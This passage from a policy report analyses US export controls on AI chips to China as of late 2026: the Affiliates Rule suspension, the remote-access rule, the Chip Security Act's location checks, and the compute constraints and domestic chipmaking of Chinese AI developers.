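Chips also became part of a wider trade dispute. On 30 September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on some listed companies to any business they at least half-owned. Without the rule, a company on the Entity List can buy through a subsidiary with a different name until BIS finds and lists the subsidiary. In October China announced broad new restrictions on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, each government suspended its new measure for a year.

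The American suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026. BIS extended it to 10 January 2027 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which gives no reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the truce, and China's actions support that reading. On 9 November China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It did the same for penalties on another 11. *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, links the decision to trade talks held in New York and Washington in September.

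In early December 2026 the Affiliates Rule was still suspended, and the suspension had about five weeks left. The suspension matters more for chipmaking equipment and design software, which China needs to make its own chips, than for finished AI chips, because any company with a Chinese parent already needs a licence for those.

The United States gained little from this exchange. It gave up a new control, and in return China suspended restrictions it had announced only after that control appeared, so both countries ended up roughly where they had been in September 2025. But American officials had learned that China could respond to an export control by causing a shortage, which may have made them more cautious about imposing another.

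Their handling of the Entity List suggests that it did. Commerce held back from listing companies including the AI developer DeepSeek and the memory maker ChangXin, and Reuters reported that the administration did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. The halt in new listings also began in the month of the rare-earth dispute. The halt may therefore reflect administration-wide policy more than interference by individual Commerce officials, although both could have played a part.

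Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip". The administration has also used them to reward friends. In July 2026 it loosened controls on the United Arab Emirates, a tier 2 country under the old rule, to improve relations. Chips are useful in both bargaining and AI governance because other countries want them and cannot easily get them elsewhere. A requirement that American developers test their models has no such value to Beijing, so a president has less reason to trade it away.

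An unstable policy does harm even when no chips are sold. Chatham House argues that allies such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan need a consistent American position to plan their industries, but saw the White House relaxing controls while Congress tried to tighten them. A Dutch official who asks ASML to give up sales to support an American policy will want some assurance that the policy will last.

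### Congress tries to fix the rules in law

Some members of Congress want to limit the president's freedom to approve sales. The AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill from Republican Representative Brian Mast, would treat exports of advanced chips to China somewhat like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress before licensing a sale, and Congress could then pass a resolution to block it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs, approved the bill in January 2026.

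A review of this kind would mainly delay sales and publicize them, because the president could veto the resolution and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. But members would know the buyer and the quantity while they could still act. At present they depend on what BIS chooses to share. Kessler said in July that Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications, but members have no formal power over any of them.

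Other bills have been advancing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senate Republicans agreed to include two chip measures in a large amendment to it. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to report their location. A bill from Senator Pete Ricketts would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to manufacturers in hostile nations, and would apply American controls to the companies of allies that refused. Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October.

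An industry group whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google asked congressional leaders to leave location tracking out, arguing that customers abroad would stop trusting American products. Anthropic did not join the campaign. The Dutch government objected to the equipment bill on ASML's behalf, and China said that such measures would disrupt the global supply chain. In November, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argued that the chip measures would harm the American industry and did not belong in a defence bill.

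The Nvidia scandal strengthened supporters of tighter controls. By 24 November, Talking Points Memo reported, enough Republicans favoured them that a bill might pass with a veto-proof majority. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Lawmakers were still trying to add them to the final defence bill that day.

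### Support, lobbying and retaliation

Concentrating on chips has drawn both support and opposition, with the strongest support in Congress. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none, a margin few other AI proposals could expect. Lobbying and retaliation have had more effect on the executive branch, which can license a chip or suspend a rule in days. It licensed H200 sales and halted listings despite two years of bipartisan concern.

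The lobbying is intense partly because chip controls cost so few companies sales. Nvidia has a great deal to lose and can send its chief executive to see the president. Any harm from selling the chips would fall on the public later and be hard to trace. Using many levers would not remove this problem, since AI developers lobby too, but no single company would have as much at stake in every rule.

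Retaliation depends more on whom a measure targets than on how many levers a government uses. China retaliated against the Affiliates Rule because it hurt Chinese companies, and that rule covered many goods besides chips. Beijing would have much less reason to punish the United States for screening DNA orders or testing American models. A government that relies on export controls should therefore weigh the likely retaliation before imposing them, and perhaps secure its own supply of rare earths first.

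Some of the political support for chip controls would not transfer to other levers. Schumer and Cotton talk about chips mainly as a contest with China, and a senator who votes to keep processors from the Chinese army may have no wish to regulate OpenAI. If Congress dropped the chip bills, it would not necessarily take up a bill on developers' duties, although the two do compete for space in a crowded legislative calendar.

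That support may also be brief. Scott endorsed the bills during a scandal, and Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the same committee, acknowledged that his party's interest might fade if Trump pushed back. This is a reason to put the most important controls into law while they have the votes to pass. A future president could still grant licences generously under a statute, but could not suspend it for two months at a time to keep trade talks going unless Congress had allowed this.

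## The remote-access rule and the Chip Security Act

A statute would make chip controls harder to suspend, but people could still evade them. In November 2026 the US government adopted a rule against one kind of evasion, in which Chinese companies rent overseas chips that they are not allowed to buy. Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some way of checking that exported AI chips had not been diverted. Both measures focus on chips, and both affect how much work BIS's few investigators have.

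### Renting chips abroad

Nvidia needs a licence to sell H100s to a company in Shanghai. Until November 2026, however, the same company could rent H100s in a Malaysian data centre. It could send its code and data over the internet, train a model there and download the weights to China.

BIS had knowingly left this gap open. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the agency concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. It similarly held that letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export if the person could not download it. In 2009 nobody was renting thousands of processors to train a language model, so the question probably seemed minor.

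A company that rents chips is easier to control than one that owns them, because the provider can see how much compute it uses and can cut off its access. Some American officials might therefore prefer that Chinese companies rent chips in Malaysia rather than smuggle them into China. But cutting off access does not recover the weights of a finished model that the company has already downloaded. It is more effective against a company that needs rented chips every day to serve its customers.

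### Which data centres and customers the rule covers

BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, formally ending the AI Diffusion Rule. It is an interim final rule, which means it binds companies while the public can still comment on it. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

Under the rule, according to BIS, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply a "significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. BIS will consider each application on its merits. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape the rule by avoiding obvious questions.

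Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Together they would draw just under one megawatt before cooling. Running for three months at 40 per cent of their top speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, around a fortieth of the revoked executive order's reporting level of 10^26. The threshold is therefore low enough to affect training runs well below the frontier.

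The total covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, sites that share resources and balance work as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers. It would have trouble training one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. Inference, or running the model to answer users' questions, is much easier to divide because each site can run its own copy. So the rule will probably restrict training more than inference, although inference takes most of the world's AI compute.

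A licence may also become necessary long after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Thailand starts with local customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a new transfer. The owner or operator must then apply for a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the rule, although sellers can sometimes avoid export controls when a product contains only a little American technology.

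Data centres that were already above the limit must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. Licences took an average of 62 days in 2025, so an operator that spends a month on its paperwork could easily miss the deadline.

The rule appears to leave out data centres in the United States, because it applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Wiley therefore reads it as narrowing the old position on cloud computing without overturning it. American officials can demand records from a company in Virginia more easily than from one in Malaysia. But a government that wanted to use cloud access as a separate lever would have to regulate the rental of computing power itself, wherever the servers were.

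### Recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the next video or product to show someone. BIS exempts them because, in its view, they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption also spares Chinese retailers and social media companies, whose foreign customers need fast service from nearby servers.

The exemption will be hard to police, because a processor that ranks videos can also train a language model. ByteDance runs TikTok and also develops language models. If it rents 5,000 processors in Singapore for TikTok, some will sit idle when demand falls at night, and ByteDance could use them to train its models. An inspector couldn't tell the difference by looking at the machines. To check the exemption, BIS would need records of the jobs that the tenant ran, and perhaps someone able to tell whether the records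 were accurate.

A limit on how many processors a company can use under the exemption would be easier to enforce, since officials could compare it with the number of people using the service. But it might penalise a company whose audience was growing quickly.

### Five countries and the foundries

BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless they are for an American company. It says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The secretary of commerce can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

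Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence if the exporter reports the shipments. Microsoft could equip a data centre in Malaysia without waiting for BIS, while a Malaysian competitor would have to wait for a licence. The exemption spares BIS many applications from companies it can already supervise at home. It also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, which the affected countries will probably notice.

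Under this part of the rule, sellers in the Megaspeed case would have needed a licence to ship chips to Singapore or Malaysia, and BIS could have asked about Megaspeed's owners before the chips left. Prosecutors would also have an easier job, because they could prove that a shipment lacked a licence without tracing the chips to China.

Honest buyers will also have to wait. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, whose Illinois company sells servers in Malaysia, as worrying about "vilifying an entire region". His customers had already passed background checks and now face another layer of compliance. He still supported the safeguards if they got products to the right people.

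The rule also covers Chinese companies that design their own chips and have them made abroad. A foundry may not know what a design is for, and a customer can lie about it. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* describes a January 2025 rule that broadened licence requirements for foundries and for the companies that package and test the chips. They must presume that certain advanced chips are AI processors for data centres unless they can show otherwise.

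The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is on neither BIS's approved list nor its authorised list. The remaining ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for tighter controls, gives a reason for concern, saying that TSMC came under investigation after chips it had made turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company under US restrictions. Tightening the presumption puts more of the burden on a few large manufacturers, where chip controls have the best chance of working.

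### What BIS has to find out now

Data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must all investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. BIS then has to judge whether they did so properly. Before the rule, its officials mainly needed to know who was buying a chip, what the buyer intended to do with it and where it ended up. For foreign data centres they now also need to establish:

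- who ultimately owns the tenants, as well as the data centre;
- how much computing power Chinese tenants use, counting linked sites together;
- whether a tenant that claims the exemption is really running a recommender system;
- whether any of this has changed since the chips arrived.

Most of these facts are in contracts and computer logs, so visiting the building will not reveal them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes limits on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing how compute accumulates and how people use it over time. After a single shipment of chips, the tenants using them can change every month.

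Private companies will do much of the checking. Nvidia has strong reasons to help, because demand for its chips exceeds supply and it can choose its customers. Faisal, citing The Information, says Nvidia now asks for customer lists before allocating chips to neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that buy processors mainly to rent them out. These lists give investigators somewhere to start, but a Chinese customer can rent through a company with a Singaporean name and owner.

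BIS's position is also awkward because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The Treasury and the National Security Council may have acted faster than the Commerce Department would have, but BIS's staff will have to interpret terms such as "linked" and "recommender system", and decide what to do about companies that thought they were following the opinions of 2009 and 2014. Morrison Foerster says some of the notice's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable.

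### What the Chip Security Act would require

The remote-access rule is of little use against someone who has secretly moved the chips. Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to deal with this. Exporters and buyers already have to obey rules about where chips go, and the bill would add a way to check that they do.

The Chip Security Act allows checks other than location tracking, though supporters usually describe it as a location-tracking bill. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists three kinds of checks and lets the secretary of commerce approve more.

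| Check | How it works | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Someone periodically counts the chips at the approved site | Machines that leave between visits, or replicas |
| Certification | A US-headquartered company that securely controls the chips periodically confirms that it has them all | Mistakes or dishonesty by that company |
| Location by ping | A trusted server uses an exchange of signals with the chip to verify where it is | Who is renting the chip and what it is computing |
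| Another mechanism | The secretary decides | Depends on the mechanism |

The Commerce Department would need to choose only one of these. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the department up to one year after enactment to impose the requirement, in consultation with the State, Defense and Energy departments. The check must detect diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. The feasibility condition protects companies from having to invent a new technique, but it could also prevent officials from requiring a better one that becomes available six months later.

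Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the bill calls the audits "periodic", which does not mean unannounced. An owner who knows the date can set out replicas beforehand, as prosecutors say happened in the Supermicro case. A surprise visit would make this harder, but someone would still need to switch the machines on to check that they are real.

The bill's wording has changed several times. An August 2025 version (House Rules Committee, 2025) called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". The version offered as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026) starts with an assessment of ways to tell whether someone has illegally diverted or "accessed" a chip. "Accessed" could cover remote use. If so, Commerce would need more than a location check, because a chip rented remotely stays where it should be.

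By early December the bill was close to becoming law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December Tim Scott gave the last approval negotiators needed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not yet published the final text, so its list of checks and its deadline could differ from earlier versions. If the bill passed at the end of December with a one-year deadline, Commerce could wait until the end of 2027 to impose the requirement. The March text covers chips when someone exports or transfers them, so it would not apply to chips already abroad unless they changed hands.

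### Finding a chip by timing its reply

A location check can start with a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sending the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the landmark server measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 2,000 km in 10 milliseconds. The signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers within that time is probably no more than about 1,000 km from the landmark. A cheat might use a radio or laser link through the air, where signals travel at about 300,000 km per second, so the strict limit is 1,500 km.

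The chip will usually be much closer than this, because cables do not run in straight lines and the equipment along the way delays the signal. Each millisecond of delay adds 100 km to the fibre estimate and 150 km to the strict limit. A chip can also be made to look farther away by delaying its reply, but it cannot be made to look closer than it is. A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow one proves very little about where the chip is.

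How useful this is depends on geography. Hainan island, in southern China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, and the Chinese mainland is farther, so a chip that answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in either place. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, a little over 300 km away, has plenty of time to answer. Checking chips in Hanoi is much harder, because the city is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a chip there would have to answer a local landmark within about one millisecond, and chips on slow connections would often fail.

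Using several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of every landmark that got a quick answer. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the accuracy is about 20 miles at best. A signal takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back through fibre. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to identify a city but not a building, and most export rules need no more than that if the aim is to keep chips out of China.

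Even a perfect result proves only that something holding the chip's secret key is near the landmark. If a smuggler extracted the key and put it on a cheap computer in Malaysia, that computer could answer for a chip in Beijing. The method's security therefore depends on how well the chip protects its key. The result also doesn't show who is renting the chip. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, but it may also be switched off, broken or behind a firewall.

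The method would work well against the trick that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case, because a non-working replica has no key and so cannot respond, even if it looks real to an inspector.

### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about Foster's account.

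Foster has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia's actions since then support him. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the location and identity of their chips. The software estimates location partly from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin. The software already monitors more than 100,000 processors, but Megaspeed alone imported more than 100,000, so it still has to be shown to work on a larger scale.

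The association and Foster may both be right, because they could mean different things by "feasible". Locating a chip is clearly possible when its owner cooperates, but much harder when the owner has the money, time and laboratory to attack the hardware. Nvidia's tool has mostly monitored customers who chose to use it, so its record provides little evidence about smugglers. Congress should still not reject the method for that reason, since having to extract keys from thousands of chips would make smuggling slower and more expensive.

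The industry also objects on grounds of cost and trust. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a news report, quotes the association as warning that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips. Nvidia gives its software away, so cost is a weaker objection than it was. The objection about trust is harder to settle, because a Brazilian bank, for example, may not want Washington to know where its servers are. GeoComply, which supports the bill, says that better location checks would benefit American security and industry, but it also works in location verification.

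Another objection is that location features could give hackers a way into the chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes this argument and adds that the damage could spread to allies that rely on American technology. Any added software can contain mistakes, but the risk depends on what the software can do. A program that only signs a number and returns it needs far less control over the machine than one that can switch it off, and the checks the bill lists do not require a remote off switch.

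### The effect on investigators' time

FDD Action argues that BIS cannot keep up with smuggling at its current scale and that location checks would make up for this. Automated pings would save investigators the most time, because a program can check every registered chip in a country in one morning, while officers visiting sites manage a few hundred checks a year. Officers could then visit only the sites where chips had stopped responding.

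That saving depends on how many legitimate chips fail the test. If a million chips each had to respond once a day and one in a thousand failed for innocent reasons, the test would produce a thousand alerts a day, more than BIS could investigate. Sellers would need to examine the alerts first, and BIS could concentrate on large groups of chips that stopped responding together. A cloud company may lose contact with eight processors because one server broke, but it would need to explain losing contact with 5,000.

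The other checks in the bill would save BIS officers less time. If they did the audits themselves, the Act would add to their work. Certification would take less of their time, and it suits a large American cloud company that runs its own data centres. But it would be a poor check on the kind of reseller that officials worry about most, and the draft does not allow it for companies without a US headquarters. How much the Act helps therefore depends heavily on which check Commerce selects. Former officials accuse Commerce's leaders of blocking smuggling investigations, so Congress might do better to give the department less discretion and require pings for large shipments to risky countries.

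The remote-access rule will almost certainly add to BIS's work, at least at first. The licensing staff, which has hardly grown in a decade, must handle applications for five countries and from existing data centres. Investigators must learn to audit tenants as well as find chips. The rule also gives BIS a chance to stop suspicious sales in advance, and reviewing one application for 10,000 processors may take less effort than searching for them later. The rule could save time in the five countries if BIS processes licences promptly. Monitoring tenants elsewhere will take continuous effort, and there is no obvious way to automate it without seeing what customers run.

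Both measures mainly repair the existing lever, chip controls. The Chip Security Act helps officials enforce rules about where chips may go. The remote-access rule goes further by restricting a service that BIS had not restricted before, but it does so through conditions on the hardware. It relies on the same agency and export law as the ban on sales, and it would stop being effective if China could rent good chips that the United States did not control. A future administration could also suspend it as easily as the Affiliates Rule was suspended. Nvidia has asked Congress to authorise the rule by statute, and Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, another bill bound for the defence package, covers remote access.

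The most useful addition may be giving people outside the Commerce Department the evidence. Fleet Intelligence could show Nvidia that a customer's chips had disappeared, and Nvidia could stop supplying that customer without waiting for a listing, as it did with Megaspeed. If every seller could see the same warning, a smuggler would have more trouble finding another supplier.

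## Chinese AI developers under chip controls

Location checks and remote-access rules are worth the trouble only if a shortage of chips holds Chinese developers back. Those developers have released many strong models since 2022, which critics of the controls take as proof that the policy has failed. But the developers also keep saying that they don't have enough compute. They could be short of chips and still release strong models, because a company can make up for missing chips in several ways, though each takes time.

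### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. R1 works through a problem step by step before answering, and it did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, apparently because investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had assumed.

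DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, using 2.788 million chip-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million, the figure that made headlines. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each word fragment it processes, and it trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. By the usual rule of six operations per active weight per fragment, the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

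Nvidia designed the H800 to satisfy the October 2022 export rules, which limited how fast a chip could exchange data with others. It calculated as fast as an H100, but its links to neighbouring chips ran at less than half the speed. DeepSeek's engineers worked around the slow links when training V3, partly by reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication. They also did much of the arithmetic in a less precise number format, which is faster. BIS stopped sales of the H800 to China in October 2023. V3 shows how much good engineers could do with chips that the 2022 rules allowed, but it is little evidence of what they could have done without those chips.

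The $5.576 million covered only the final training run. DeepSeek's report excludes earlier research and experiments from that figure, which also leaves out salaries and the price of the hardware. At $25,000 each, 2,048 processors would cost about $51 million. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia processors of the H100's generation. DeepSeek has not confirmed this. In a *Nature* paper in September 2025, DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000 on 512 H800s, but that covered only turning V3 into R1.

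DeepSeek-V3 was less of a break from earlier gains in training efficiency than the market's reaction suggested. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released 21 months earlier, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly six times as much as V3. V3 was the better model, so the efficiency gain was larger than that ratio, but developers everywhere were quickly reducing the compute they needed at the time.

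### How far behind the best Chinese models are

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek admits to a gap of three to six months in its own paper on V4, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The Council thinks the gap may be widening because American companies use their AI to speed up work on the next models. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

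Other measures make the two countries look almost level. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that Chinese models trailed US models by 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (ChinaTechNews.com, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure continues the trend that Bloomberg found.

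A small gap in test scores is compatible with a lag of seven to nine months. If the best American model answers 96 per cent of a test correctly and the best Chinese model 93 per cent, the gap is about 3 per cent, even if American models passed 93 per cent most of a year ago. Scores also converge when a test has too few hard questions left to separate the models. Measuring the lag in months avoids this problem, so seven to nine months is the better guide to how far behind Chinese developers are, although the estimate still depends on the choice of tests.

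The lag may be longer in the abilities that worry governments most. In July 2026, American and British government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest leading models on cyberattack tasks, though Chinese models were climbing the general rankings that summer.

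All these comparisons use released models. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on some of the company's unreleased models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to similar data from OpenAI. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released by then, scored 179.4, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic had an internal model at 181.8 in September and another at 186.3 in November, so its own researchers were at least two months ahead of its customers. Chinese companies may also hold models back, so the real gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

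Chinese developers themselves blame a lack of compute for part of the gap. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to a smaller training run. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that serving customers took most of his team's compute, while American companies could devote huge amounts to research. The executives' remarks may be excuses for coming second, but the admission in DeepSeek's paper is fairly convincing because a company selling a model gains little by explaining its weaknesses in a technical paper.

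### Making chips at home

Chinese companies can smuggle American chips or rent them abroad, but only a domestic supply would free them from American decisions. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, called Ascend, and SMIC makes them.

Controls on equipment limit both the quality and the number of chips China can make. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, so SMIC prints its best chips with older machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres instead of 13.5. To make lines much finer than that light allows in one pass, SMIC prints a layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment, so a factory gets fewer working chips a month from the same equipment.

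For years these older machines were much easier to buy. The United States restricted exports of its own chipmaking tools in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan added controls in 2023, but China still provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. Factories that stocked up on machines before the rules tightened can keep using them as long as they can get parts and repairs. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. It could produce the light but had not made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for doing so.

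Memory may be the tighter limit. BIS restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, after Chinese companies had stockpiled millions of units, mostly from Samsung. According to Bloomberg, Huawei planned in September 2025 to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. SemiAnalysis calculated the same month that ChangXin, the main Chinese memory maker, could supply enough memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 of them, so the plan depended on stockpiled or smuggled memory. Huawei doesn't publish its output, and these forecasts may have been too high or too low.

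Even the full 600,000 910Cs would have supplied a modest amount of compute. A 910C runs at about four fifths of the speed of an H100, so a year's production would equal roughly 470,000 H100s. That is less than Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, under half of the compute Commerce was ready to license in H200s, and about 2 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

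In September 2025, Huawei published a roadmap for its planned chips. The table compares two of them with two Nvidia chips. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second in an 8-bit number format.

| Chip | First available | Speed | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 1,979 | 141 gigabytes | 4.8 terabytes a second |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 to 2025 | about 4,500 | about 190 gigabytes | 8 terabytes a second |
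| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Planned for late 2026 | 1,000 | 144 gigabytes | 4 terabytes a second |
| Huawei Ascend 960 | Planned for late 2027 | 2,000 | 288 gigabytes | 9.6 terabytes a second |

If Huawei keeps to its schedule, its chips will match the H200's speed more than three years after Nvidia started selling the H200. Huawei's chips are closer to Nvidia's in memory, which helps more with running a model than with training one. Huawei also compensates by linking more chips, with 384 of its 910C chips in each CloudMatrix system. The system is about 1.7 times as fast as an Nvidia rack with 72 chips, but SemiAnalysis estimated that it uses nearly four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity, so the shortage of chips matters more than the extra power use.

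Training has been harder than inference to move to Huawei's chips, because one fault can halt thousands of linked chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into repeated failures and gone back to Nvidia. DeepSeek has made more progress with inference. On 1 December 2026 it released for free the software it uses to run models on Ascend chips (Chu 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). Most such software had been written for Nvidia's chips, and every company that wanted to switch had to adapt it.

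DeepSeek now wants to try training on Huawei chips again. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang had told investors this was a major priority, and that he expected the first training chips from Huawei as early as the fourth quarter of 2026. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, calls the planned V5 model a crucial test for a Chinese alternative to Nvidia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes the plan to unnamed industry sources. The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* cites two people who said DeepSeek is also helping Huawei design later chips. A chip designer learns a great deal from customers who train large models. Nvidia has had many such customers for years, and the controls gave Huawei some by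 cutting Chinese developers off from Nvidia.

### Needing less compute each year

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, and no customs officer can stop them at a border. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

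C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The researchers found k by comparing models of different sizes within three families that Meta had released, since the models in each family shared the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

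At that rate, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP needs about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. A three-month run on H100s working at 40 per cent of their top speed would take about 32,500 chips at first, 5,400 a year later and 900 after two years. The last figure is only slightly above the 760 or so at which the remote-access rule starts to apply.

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three families give different values of k. Each row below starts from 10^26 FLOP.

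| Model family used for k | Yearly saving | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | H100s for a three-month run after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
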